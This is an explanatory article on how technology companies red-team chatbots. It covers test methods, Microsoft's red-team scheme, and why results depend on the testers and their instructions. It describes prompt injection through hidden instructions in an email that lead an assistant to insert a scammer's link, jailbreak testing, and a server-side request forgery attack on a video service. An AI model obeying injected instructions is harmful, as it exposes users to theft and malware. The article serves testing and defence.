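# How large technology companies red-team their chatbots, and why failures still reach the public

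## What AI red teaming is and when companies do it

AI red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour, in the role of an attacker or an ordinary user. Companies that build chatbots do it mostly before release, to find out how the product responds when someone pressures it, tricks it, or asks something its makers didn't anticipate. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) divides the usual exercise into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the faults and test later models. Testers mostly draw out this behaviour with prompts, which they write by hand or generate with a program.

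### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

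A red team in this tradition changes its methods when the other side finds a way to counter them. In *Red Teaming*, Sandoz (2001) drew on his experience leading the red team in a US military experiment on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. He wanted "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary". He also noted a looser usage, in which red teaming means any process that plays devil's advocate against a plan. Both senses are used in AI, and some of the confusion about the term comes from people using it in different senses.

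Computer security adopted the idea early. According to The CyberWire, a security news outlet, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against MULTICS, an operating system that preceded Unix. Majumdar and colleagues say the National Security Agency had the first security units called red teams, in the 1980s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently defines a security red team as a group with authority to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026). Such a team usually has a specific target, and it is fairly clear afterwards whether it got in.

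Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Bad answers are harder to recognise than security flaws, though, and CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop of academics, officials and company staff that the field had no agreed best practices and that people could not even agree on what it means to "break" a model.

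### What the term covers

The best-known official definition comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It called AI red-teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order said that dedicated teams most often do this work with adversarial methods, and it counted discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse among the flaws. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* pointed out that this is much broader than the security meaning, because the flaws need not concern security and "most often" leaves room for tests without an adversary.

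President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but in March 2026 NIST's glossary still defined *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in the order's words.

People in the industry use the term both more broadly and more narrowly than that. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) observed that it had come to include any program that lets users see which prompts bring out bad answers. Automation has broadened the term further, because software that sends thousands of prepared attacks to a model closely resembles an ordinary safety test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses this overlap. Some of the people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teamers at work, used the term more narrowly. Staff at outside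 contractors described their job as simulating adversaries to find technical risks, and a risk manager compared red teaming to content moderation done in advance.

A company's statement that it red-teamed its chatbot means little unless readers know who did the testing, what they tested, and which harms they looked for. A commercial developer may care most about false answers and banned content, while a team with a national-security brief checks whether the chatbot will help with biological or chemical weapons. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard acknowledged that common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with uses in other fields. When NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still asking the public to comment on its definitions of AI testing terms.

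### The model and the system around it

An imaginary furniture shop wants a customer-service chatbot, so it rents a language model from an AI developer. The shop's engineers add written instructions (be polite, stick to the shop's products, never promise a refund above a certain sum), a filter for abusive text, a search function for the help pages, and a tool that looks up orders and pays refunds. The trained network is the model, and the whole product is the system. The 2023 order made much the same distinction, treating the model as one component of an information system.

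A tester who has only the model can learn whether it will write insults or explain how to build a weapon, but not whether one customer can see another customer's order, because the model is not connected to any orders. The tester also cannot learn whether the chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a product review, and the model follows them. That depends on whether the system feeds reviews to the model and what the model can do next.

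CSET likewise argues that when an app exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, tests of the model alone will miss failures that arise between the parts. Yet it says most exercises examine only the model, largely because testers have little time. NIST adds that the developer, who understands the model, may never see how a reseller uses it, and that the shop knows its customers but has little insight into the model. A thorough test of the furniture chatbot would therefore need both the developer and the shop to take part.

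### Four ways to test the same chatbot

Red teaming is one method among several, and companies' accounts of their testing often run them together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions scored the same way for every model. The furniture shop could write 500 questions about deliveries and returns, each with a known right answer, and run them again whenever it changes the model. That would show how often the chatbot gets the return period right and whether the new version does better than the old one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends such tests particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective. A benchmark doesn't test how the chatbot handles questions that nobody wrote down. The shop's 500 questions would probably not include one from a customer who asks, halfway through a complaint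 about a collapsed bed, whether she should see a doctor about her back.

Red teamers would try to make the shop's chatbot fail. They might request a refund for a sofa they never bought, or claim to be the shop's manager and ask for a stranger's address. They might also try to make the chatbot so strict that it turns away an honest customer. If they succeed, the shop learns that the failure can happen, but not how many customers will run into it. If they don't, a later attacker might still succeed.

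In a user study, the shop would recruit people, ask them to return an armchair with the chatbot's help, and watch them do it. This would show whether customers misread correct answers or trust wrong ones enough to act on them. A few dozen participants doing an ordinary task will seldom encounter rare failures. *Organization Matters* found that red-teaming practice tends to overlook this kind of research or give it low priority.

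An A/B test gives some real customers the new version and others the old one, then compares their reactions. The shop would learn whether fewer people ask for a human, whether more of them finish a return, and which version they rate higher. The test can include many customers, which makes small differences visible. But customers' reactions don't show whether the answers were correct, and a chatbot that promised everyone a refund might easily get the better ratings. The test also exposes real customers to the chatbot's mistakes.

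Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists methods related to red teaming, including propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the system than with the means they already have.

Some direct evidence indicates that the choice of test method changes the result. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set up three kinds of test for chatbots: fixed prompts to confirm what a product can do, red teaming to stress-test it, and field testing to see how people normally use it. The pilot report (NIST, 2025) includes the test materials. For a meal planner, one fixed prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a person with nut allergies. Red teamers were told to get a forbidden ingredient into a recipe or make the chatbot withhold harmless food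 advice. Field testers planned a meal to their own tastes. Afterwards, the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, while the field testers answered questions about trust and whether they would cook the dish.

NIST combined such questionnaires with annotators' assessments of the dialogues. The example scores below concern validity and reliability, roughly whether the output met the needs of its intended use. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

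| Chatbot | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The chatbots and tasks differ, so results can only be compared within a row. In each row, a different method raised the most concern. The travel planner would have looked almost faultless if tested only on fixed prompts. The TV guide did worst with ordinary users, mainly because they rated it more harshly (5.00) than the annotators did (3.58). This was a pilot with only three to eight fixed prompts per task, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, it seems unlikely from these results that any one method could replace the others.

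### Where red teaming falls in a release

In outline, a company trains a model, tests it internally, fixes what it can, decides whether to release it, and monitors the product after launch. Red teaming happens mainly during internal testing, though a company can repeat it at any later stage.

Suppose the furniture shop's testers discover that the chatbot refunds anyone who claims to be the manager. The team records the fault and ranks it against the others. It can then ask the developer to retrain the model, which is slow, add a line to the instructions, which takes a minute but which the model may ignore when a user pushes back, or put a limit into the refund tool itself, which applies whatever the model writes. After any of these fixes, someone has to test again, because a stricter chatbot may now refuse people who are owed their money. CSET says that red teaming does not improve security,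 "it only attempts to measure it". Majumdar and colleagues regard tracking, fixing and rechecking faults as essential, and call red teaming without these steps performative.

Some faults will remain, and organisations do not have to fix every risk that a red team identifies. A company deciding whether to release a product must therefore judge which known faults are tolerable, without knowing what others exist. It can find more of them by letting a small group use the product first. CSET suggests such beta tests as a supplement to red teaming because they are more open-ended and show testers how people actually behave.

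A red-team report describes a chatbot only as it was when tested. After launch, a new version of the model, a rewritten instruction or a different filter can change the chatbot's behaviour and make the results out of date. The 2023 order therefore covered monitoring after deployment as well as testing before use.

Majumdar and colleagues think companies start red teaming too late. They would have red teams start at the first proposal, when the company is deciding whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For example, whether the furniture shop's chatbot should be able to pay refunds is a design decision, and testers who receive a finished product with a list of forbidden outputs may never get to question it.

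### Why a chatbot is harder to test than ordinary software

The shop's old refund form had a box for the order number and a menu of reasons. A tester could try every reason, enter an order number that did not exist, and be fairly confident of the result. The same entry always produced the same outcome, and if that outcome was wrong, a programmer could find the faulty line of code.

People can type anything into a chatbot. Even with a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10^60 possible twenty-word messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and conversations can include many messages. NIST describes a "combinatorial explosion" of elements and situations that evaluators might want to examine with finite time and money. Engineers usually handle such problems by testing the parts separately and then testing how they fit together, but this works poorly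 for chatbots because it is hard to predict how the model will affect everything built on top of it.

A chatbot's answers also vary, because it often chooses its words partly by chance. The same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Suppose the furniture chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain question one time in fifty. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing the fault. If each run is independent, even asking fifty times will miss it more than a third of the time.

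Benchmarks have the same problem. Future Ethics's summary of NIST's report AI 800-3 explains that a model's score on particular questions is not the same as its accuracy on questions of that kind in general, and that a sound estimate has to account for the fact that a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. NIST ran 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks for the report to show how to calculate the uncertainty.

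Whether a reply is harmful also depends on its context. "You can leave it on overnight" is good advice about a night light but bad advice about an electric heater. A blunt reply that suits an impatient customer may hurt one who has just mentioned a death in the family. People have to judge these cases, and they are not always sure. In the NIST pilot, annotators gave 741 direct answers when asked whether a chatbot had broken its rules. In 111 of those answers, they said they could not tell, even though the subjects were television plots, recipes and travel plans.

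## How a company red team runs a test

Microsoft has published the fullest account of how a company's own red team works. The team's own paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), explains the framework it uses and describes five of its operations. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, when its job was mainly to find ordinary security flaws. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

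In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalled that it got access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that its tools, procedures and list of known failures did not work on the new model. "In essence, we had to start all over again," he wrote. The team was used to attacks from professional hackers and hostile states, but now it also had to think about children who wanted a chatbot to swear, and about adults with bad intentions and little technical skill.

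Microsoft's team has mostly tested the systems around models, while most of the exercises that CSET described test only the model. SC Media gives the breakdown as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants.

### Choosing the product and the harm

The team cannot test everything Microsoft releases. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025 and did about 50% more testing than the year before. But between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through pre-release reviews. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but the red team probably tested only a small share of the products and features reviewed. Microsoft uses the red team for new, high-impact technologies and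 risks. Product teams assess their own work under company-wide rules, and a central group runs standardised measurements.

Once the team has a product to test, it has to decide what could go wrong. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting with the damage someone could suffer, then working back to the ways of causing it, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter outside the laboratory than trying a favourite trick to see if it works. The paper uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The user might open a link that installs malicious software or lets a stranger copy her files.

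A red team narrows its search for failures by considering what the product can do and where people will use it. An assistant that writes summaries can mislead its user, and if it can also send email, it could forward the user's private messages. An invented detail does far more harm in a summary of medical records than in a short story, though the same language model may write both.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the goal is always to find the failure that would affect people most. She said the method is "hyper-custom every time", depending on which data and tools the product can reach and how much people trust it. This makes each test more relevant to its product but makes tests hard to compare with one another.

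### Choosing whom to imitate

The testers next choose an actor, the person whose behaviour they will copy. For the email assistant this is a scammer. The choice limits what they may do in a realistic test, because a scammer can send the victim a message but cannot read her inbox or rewrite the assistant's instructions.

Ray's 2024 Microsoft article, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, describes testers who take on personas ranging from a creative teenager playing a prank to a known adversary trying to steal data. Microsoft's scheme also covers benign users, who come across a failure by accident. According to the paper, the same harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it than when an attacker does, because the attacker had to work for it and the ordinary user may not have expected it.

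### The attack and the record of it

To imitate a scammer, a tester hides instructions in an email and sends it to a test account. The tester then plays the victim and asks the assistant to summarize the email. If the assistant follows the hidden instructions, its summary will include the scammer's link. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models often have trouble distinguishing their maker's instructions from the material they are supposed to process. A victim may see the link in a summary from an assistant she trusts without ever opening the email.

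The team describes each operation in five parts:

- **System:** the model or product under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers imitate, hostile or not.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** a tactic is a stage of the attack, such as finding out which software a service uses. A technique is a method for completing that stage. The procedure is the list of steps that someone else would need to repeat the attack.
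- **Weakness:** the fault that made the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that could follow.

Where it can, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from public catalogues of attacks kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. An operation may involve several techniques, weaknesses and impacts. The table below applies the scheme to the email assistant and to three real operations from the paper.

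| | Email assistant | User in distress | Image generator | Video application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises email | A chatbot | A model that makes images from text | A service that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | A scammer | A person in distress | An ordinary user | An attacker |
| What the tester does | Hides instructions in an email | Holds a long conversation about the distress | Asks for people in certain jobs without giving their gender | Uploads a specially made video file |
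| Weakness | The model confuses material with instructions | Poor safety training | Bias in the model | An outdated software component |
| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software | Harm to the user's mental health | Stronger gender stereotypes | Access to parts of the system closed to outsiders |

Separating a weakness from its impact is useful because a company can sometimes limit the harm without fixing the weakness. For example, engineers may not be able to completely stop a model from mistaking emails for instructions, but they can make the assistant remove unfamiliar links from its summaries.

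The scheme does not include how often a failure happens, which the paper admits is a real gap when a chatbot produces harmful text. The team also rarely knows why the model gave an answer, and needs a detailed written policy to judge whether that answer was harmful.

### What three operations demanded of the testers

In the first real operation in the table, the tester had to convincingly play a person in distress, such as someone with depressive thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The tester did not attack the chatbot. A person in distress may reveal how serious the situation is only after many messages, and the chatbot can fail without using any forbidden word, for example by giving accurate advice in a tone that makes the person feel worse.

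Siva Kumar wrote that people turn to Microsoft's assistants in situations as different as losing a pet and feeling slightly ill. He wanted testers who had experience simulating how people behave at such times, and he thought the industry handled traditional security failures better than psychological harm.

A tester also has to know what a real user would leave out. In an example from Microsoft's 2026 report, someone asks Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, about calf pain but does not mention a recent long flight. A doctor would want to know about the flight because it could change the advice. In addition to the red teaming, more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated the product before release.

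Testing the image generator involved less role-playing and more counting. The testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled by hand whether the people in them appeared to be men or women. One picture of a male boss would not have shown bias, because the model could produce it even if it depicted bosses as men and women equally often.

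Fifty images are enough to detect a strong bias but not a slight one. If a model drew male and female bosses with equal probability, about 97% of batches of 50 would contain between 18 and 32 women. A batch with only five women would be strong evidence of a bias, while one with 21 would be little evidence either way. The count also doesn't settle what the right proportion is, since some people would want equal numbers and others would want the images to match the actual workforce. This operation is more like a benchmark than an attack, except that the testers had to devise the prompts and judge every picture themselves.

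Microsoft has since done this kind of labelling on a larger scale. Before it released MAI-Image-2, another image generator, in spring 2026, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand. They found very few that might be harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. Tests of the previous version had shown that the model might add children nobody had asked for, for instance to a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

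The video application had a fault that any web service might have. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file and cause the company's server to send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. This attack, called server-side request forgery, could have given the attacker more privileges within the system. To find the fault, the tester had to work out which software the service ran and know its published flaws, so someone who only typed prompts would almost certainly have missed it.

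The repair was also unusually clear. The engineers installed a newer version of the component and cut it off from the network. The team often found conventional faults like this one. The summary of a 2024 Microsoft talk at BlueHat India, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, also mentions login credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product.

One person is unlikely to be equally good at all three jobs. Ray reports that Microsoft's security testers joined researchers studying the social harms of AI, and that the combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national-security specialist. Its members speak 17 languages between them. Siva Kumar, who doesn't give the team's size, says that 95% of them speak more than one language and that they include military veterans and people who have been in prison.

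### Who fixes the fault

Westerhoff compares her team to a car's indicator light, which shows that something is wrong but is neither the full inspection nor the mechanic. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop fixes. Between those two steps, Ray says, a separate measurement team assesses how serious the problem is. Microsoft also has a written scale, the Bug Bar, that ranks AI security flaws and harmful content by severity.

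Separating testing from repair means that the people who built a product do not evaluate their own work, and that the testers can move on to the next product. But the testers do not directly control the repair. A product team with a launch date may choose a quick filter where the testers would have preferred a redesign.

Copilot Cowork, an assistant that Microsoft made generally available in June 2026, resembles the imaginary email assistant, but it can also send messages and arrange meetings. The red team helped another internal group identify the main risks, which included prompt injection, harmful content and inaccurate work. The product's developers then ran the detailed evaluations and built the defences. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. It cannot open files that the user could not open, and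 it warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions in text.

These measures mostly limit what a successful attack could do. The approval step is probably the most useful because a person sees the message before it is sent, but the exception weakens it for users who give broad permission at the start. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the identified risks, but gives no figures in that account, so readers cannot tell how often an attack still worked.

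In its announcement of the 2025 paper, Microsoft recommends several rounds of attack, measurement and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. The aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. Microsoft does not expect the cycles to make a product completely safe.

The BlueHat India summary describes a repair that caused a new problem. Microsoft's engineers tried to stop a facial-recognition model from analyzing faces. The harder they tried, the more the model relied on clothing. A tester who checked only whether the model still used faces would have concluded that the repair was working.

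### How companies bring in outside specialists

In-house teams lack some of the knowledge they need. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a virus is dangerous, a tester has to know whether the procedure would work in a laboratory. Software cannot easily make this judgement either. Microsoft's announcement says that language models can recognise hate speech or sexual content but are less reliable at assessing content about medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear hazards.

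Microsoft hires part of this expertise. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms with general experience in AI risk and red teaming. Another eight firms and government institutes contributed specialist knowledge of severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

In July 2026 Microsoft also announced the External Red Team Alliance. Its paper *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many of the gravest failures requires knowledge of a subject, language or region that no internal team can fully supply. The alliance has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. This funding may well lead to better methods, but it does not by itself give new testers a Microsoft product to test. A second part, a network of specialists who can join tests directly, would do that, but Microsoft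 was still building it when it announced the alliance.

OpenAI has relied on outsiders for longer and written more about them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's work with external testers. OpenAI has a standing Red Teaming Network of experts from many fields. In a submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company says that more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

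OpenAI has assembled smaller expert panels for biological risks. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that specialists tested their own scenarios on a model that would answer any request, however harmful, so that refusals did not hide what it could do. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used such panels for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the user's behalf.

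OpenAI does not call these panels red teaming, a term it now reserves for stress tests of particular safeguards. It used the term more broadly in the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which describes how the company tested that model. There, OpenAI says it asked red teamers to explore what the model could do and look for new risks, as well as to stress-test its safeguards. Someone comparing the two accounts could easily think OpenAI had stopped a kind of testing that it had only renamed.

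According to the 2025 account, outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either as payment or as free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says that compensation never depends on the results.

### What other companies disclose about their teams

Published figures for red team size measure different things. Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had grown to 11 people. OpenAI reported using more than 100 outside testers on a single model, GPT-4o. A permanent employee may spend months on one question, while an outside tester may contribute a few conversations, so these figures do not show that OpenAI tested its product more thoroughly.

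Information about time is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's external testers could use successive versions of the model for several months before release, but we cannot tell from this how many hours they worked. For ChatGPT agent, according to press accounts of OpenAI's 2025 system card, 16 researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to test it. Members of the Red Teaming Network submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Without knowing how many hours the 110 attacks took, we cannot tell whether the successful ones were easy to find. OpenAI's 2025 description of its external assessments explains the different kinds of testing in detail but does not give the hours specialists spent on them.

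The conditions of a test can matter as much as its length. In the last phase of the GPT-4o tests, the red teamers held real-time conversations with the model through the voice mode of an iPhone app. This let them notice problems that a typed prompt would not reveal, such as an unsettling tone of voice.

OpenAI's more recent documents give more space to repeated and automated checks. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes jailbreak testing by OpenAI staff and outsiders, followed by repairs. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, and used automated attackers to look for new ones. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that some of the difficult requests used to compare the model with its predecessor came from real use and others from human red teamers. Past failures thus become part of a standard test, but people still have to find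 new ones.

The teams differ most in the subjects they cover. When Google introduced its AI Red Team in 2023, SecurityWeek described its task as complex technical attacks on AI systems, which is close to the traditional security meaning of red teaming. GPT-4o's testers covered a much wider range of subjects, including violence, self-harm and illegal sexual content. Microsoft's team is similarly broad. Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, from March 2026, mentions chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as well as AI systems escaping human control.

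Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has a narrower focus. The company's earlier published research used crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, to attack its models. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) focused instead on abilities that could threaten national security. The team's website now lists its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and Anthropic presents the research there as evidence for policymakers and other researchers. Separate teams at the company study how AI affects people and society. If Anthropic says that its Frontier Red Team tested a new version of Claude, its chatbot, someone probably checked whether it could help with a cyberattack, but the team may not have checked how it answers a grieving teenager.

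## Why results depend on the testers and their instructions

Critics of red teaming often call it ad hoc, meaning that testers choose its scope and method case by case, without a fixed procedure that others could repeat. Results also depend heavily on whether a tester thinks of the right thing to try. Suppose the furniture shop hires two people to test its chatbot. A former fraud investigator spends the day claiming refunds for sofas she never bought, while the father of a toddler asks whether he can skip the bracket that holds a bookcase to the wall. Both may do a good job and still report entirely different problems.

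The charge is that methods differ between exercises, that findings depend on who does the testing, and that nobody can reproduce the results. One of these claims can be true without the others. Two teams with different methods might find the same faults, and a fault that only a parent would think to look for may be easy for anyone to reproduce once the parent has written down the question.

### No two exercises are alike

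Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six publicly documented exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Companies ran five of them: Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested its language model Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON in 2023. Some organisations tested once, while others used an early round to decide where to look next. One team looked for threats to national security, but most had a broader aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Depending on the exercise, the testers were chosen experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or another language model. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the companies' exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

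Research papers on red-teaming vary just as much. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 of them by method. In 20, people wrote and judged the attacks. In 42, an AI model helped, for instance by generating test prompts. Another 14 used a program that kept altering a prompt until the model failed, and 28 targeted one specific weakness, such as poor command of less common languages. Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Only 19 focused on harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaks of private data.

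The instructions that testers receive differ too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on software. They found thirteen ways the instructions and conditions varied. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a risk and listed its subcategories. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Many organisations did not publish theirs, sometimes for fear of helping attackers.

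Variation in red teaming can be reasonable, since a therapy app and an image generator need different tests, but it becomes a problem when a company or government offers "red teaming" as an assurance. Feffer and colleagues make this argument in their 2024 survey. They say that officials and companies present red teaming as a main safeguard, but that public accounts don't make clear what it covers, who should do it, what counts as success and what happens to the findings. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

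Feffer and colleagues have some evidence for this. All six exercises found problems, none led the company to withhold its model, and the public documents often did not show whether anyone had fixed what the testers found. But their argument is more about the claims people make for red teaming than about the practice. They accept that companies may do effective work that outsiders cannot see. They also report that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This counts strongly against calling the testing itself theatre, though companies' publicity about it still might be.

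### Testers find what they look for

Time and pay influence what people try. In some timed exercises, testers kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce. This makes sense if the task is to collect bad answers, but it can leave more difficult harms completely untested. Experts prioritised different risks and explored them in more detail. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to how the organisers chose the testers and what resources they gave them.

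Testers' professional training also affects results. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through a huge number of possible prompts, and judged their work by how many attacks succeeded and how varied they were. The other two had a background in language processing and saw it as a matter of recognising bad content. Both tested whole conversations, as did one of the twenty, while the rest sent single messages. Most of the interviewees would therefore have missed the failures that Microsoft's testers looked for by posing as a person in distress in long conversations.

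Researchers' personal judgements also affected the data. One interviewee collected mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought they were more serious than fake news about celebrities. A team writing prompts about social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another researcher deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

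People who reused an existing collection of prompts avoided many of these decisions because someone else had already made them. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, they rarely questioned the definitions of harm that came with the data. One person noticed that a collection with more than 100 harmful actions mostly restated the same few in different words. A standard set of prompts makes results easier to compare, but the results still reflect the testers' preferences.

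These interviews are weak evidence about company red teams because only three of the 22 people interviewed worked in industry. Fifteen were PhD students, and one was still at school. To show that findings depend on the testers, researchers would have to give the same chatbot to several teams under the same conditions and compare their lists of faults. Neither the survey nor the interviews included such a comparison. They give good reasons to expect the lists to differ, but don't measure how much they would differ.

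### When employers narrow the search

An employer can limit the results of red-teaming by scheduling it late. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 study, draws on interviews with 17 red teamers in China. Eleven described tests that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a finding that calls for a redesign means delay and wasted work, so people have a reason not to want it.

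One interviewee, who worked for an outside contractor, tested weather-forecasting software. When his team got it to produce false disaster warnings, the leaders thought these might make entertaining publicity on social media. Then the testers got into the system behind the software and paused its weather sensors, and the defending team couldn't counter the attack. The leaders were furious, he said, and ordered the attacks to stop. A tester at another contractor recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

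Two other interviewees worked from lists of forbidden words. One belonged to a group of four who checked a bot that writes comments on a social network. Each of them covered part of the list, and they discussed only the words on it. The other had to check whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms that officials and internet-monitoring firms had compiled.

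Checking a chatbot's answers against a word list is about the most repeatable test there is, because anyone can run it again and get a clear result. But it is extremely narrow. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice or be cruel to a lonely teenager without using any word on the list. Efforts to make red teaming more consistent could also make it miss failures like these.

The interviewees had no shared idea of whom they were protecting. One mentioned people who readily believe what others tell them, another teenagers, and a third only the customers of her company's shopping platform. Few had any user research to draw on. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

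Knowing the product well can narrow the search too. One interviewee thought testers who knew how the developers had trained a model would look for faults where the developers had already added defenses. Another said a manager had told the testers to skip attacks that were already on the internet because the engineers would have fixed those. The engineers may have done so, but the testers would have had to try the attacks to confirm it.

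These findings may not hold across the industry. The study covers one country, and more than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year. Of the 15 people in its main round of interviews, only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, and five were university researchers. The account of halted attacks comes from one person. Word lists may be more common where government agencies help to write them. The interviews show that employers sometimes restrict tests in these ways, but not how often, or whether the teams at Microsoft and OpenAI face the same pressure.

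### How the strain of the work affects the tests

Red teamers spend much of their time producing and reading material most people would rather avoid. Most of the companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support. One tester said he and his colleagues had to look after their own mental health, and others relied on one another. The strain was worst for people who labeled violent or pornographic pictures and videos.

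This can change who does the testing. The engineer at the online retailer said that men at her company used to check AI-generated pornography. A male colleague told her that the images had affected his sex life, and he resigned. Managers gradually replaced the men with women, and then assigned any new female tester to the same job. Hers is a single account, but such changes could easily affect the tests. When experienced testers leave, they take their knowledge of past failures with them. When one group does all the work on a subject, its members alone decide which images count as harmful. And people who dread a type of material will probably explore it less thoroughly, whatever the test plan requires.

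Red teamers may also lack the standing to defend their findings. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Newcomers are poorly placed to insist that a product needs a redesign, especially if the testing has upset them.

Automating the attacks does not completely solve the problem, because somebody still has to read the results. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed the output of their automated experiment, they read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. A company could plan for this like any other limit on staff time. It could rotate the unpleasant subjects among trained people and record when a tester stopped early, because otherwise an incomplete test may look like one that found no failures.

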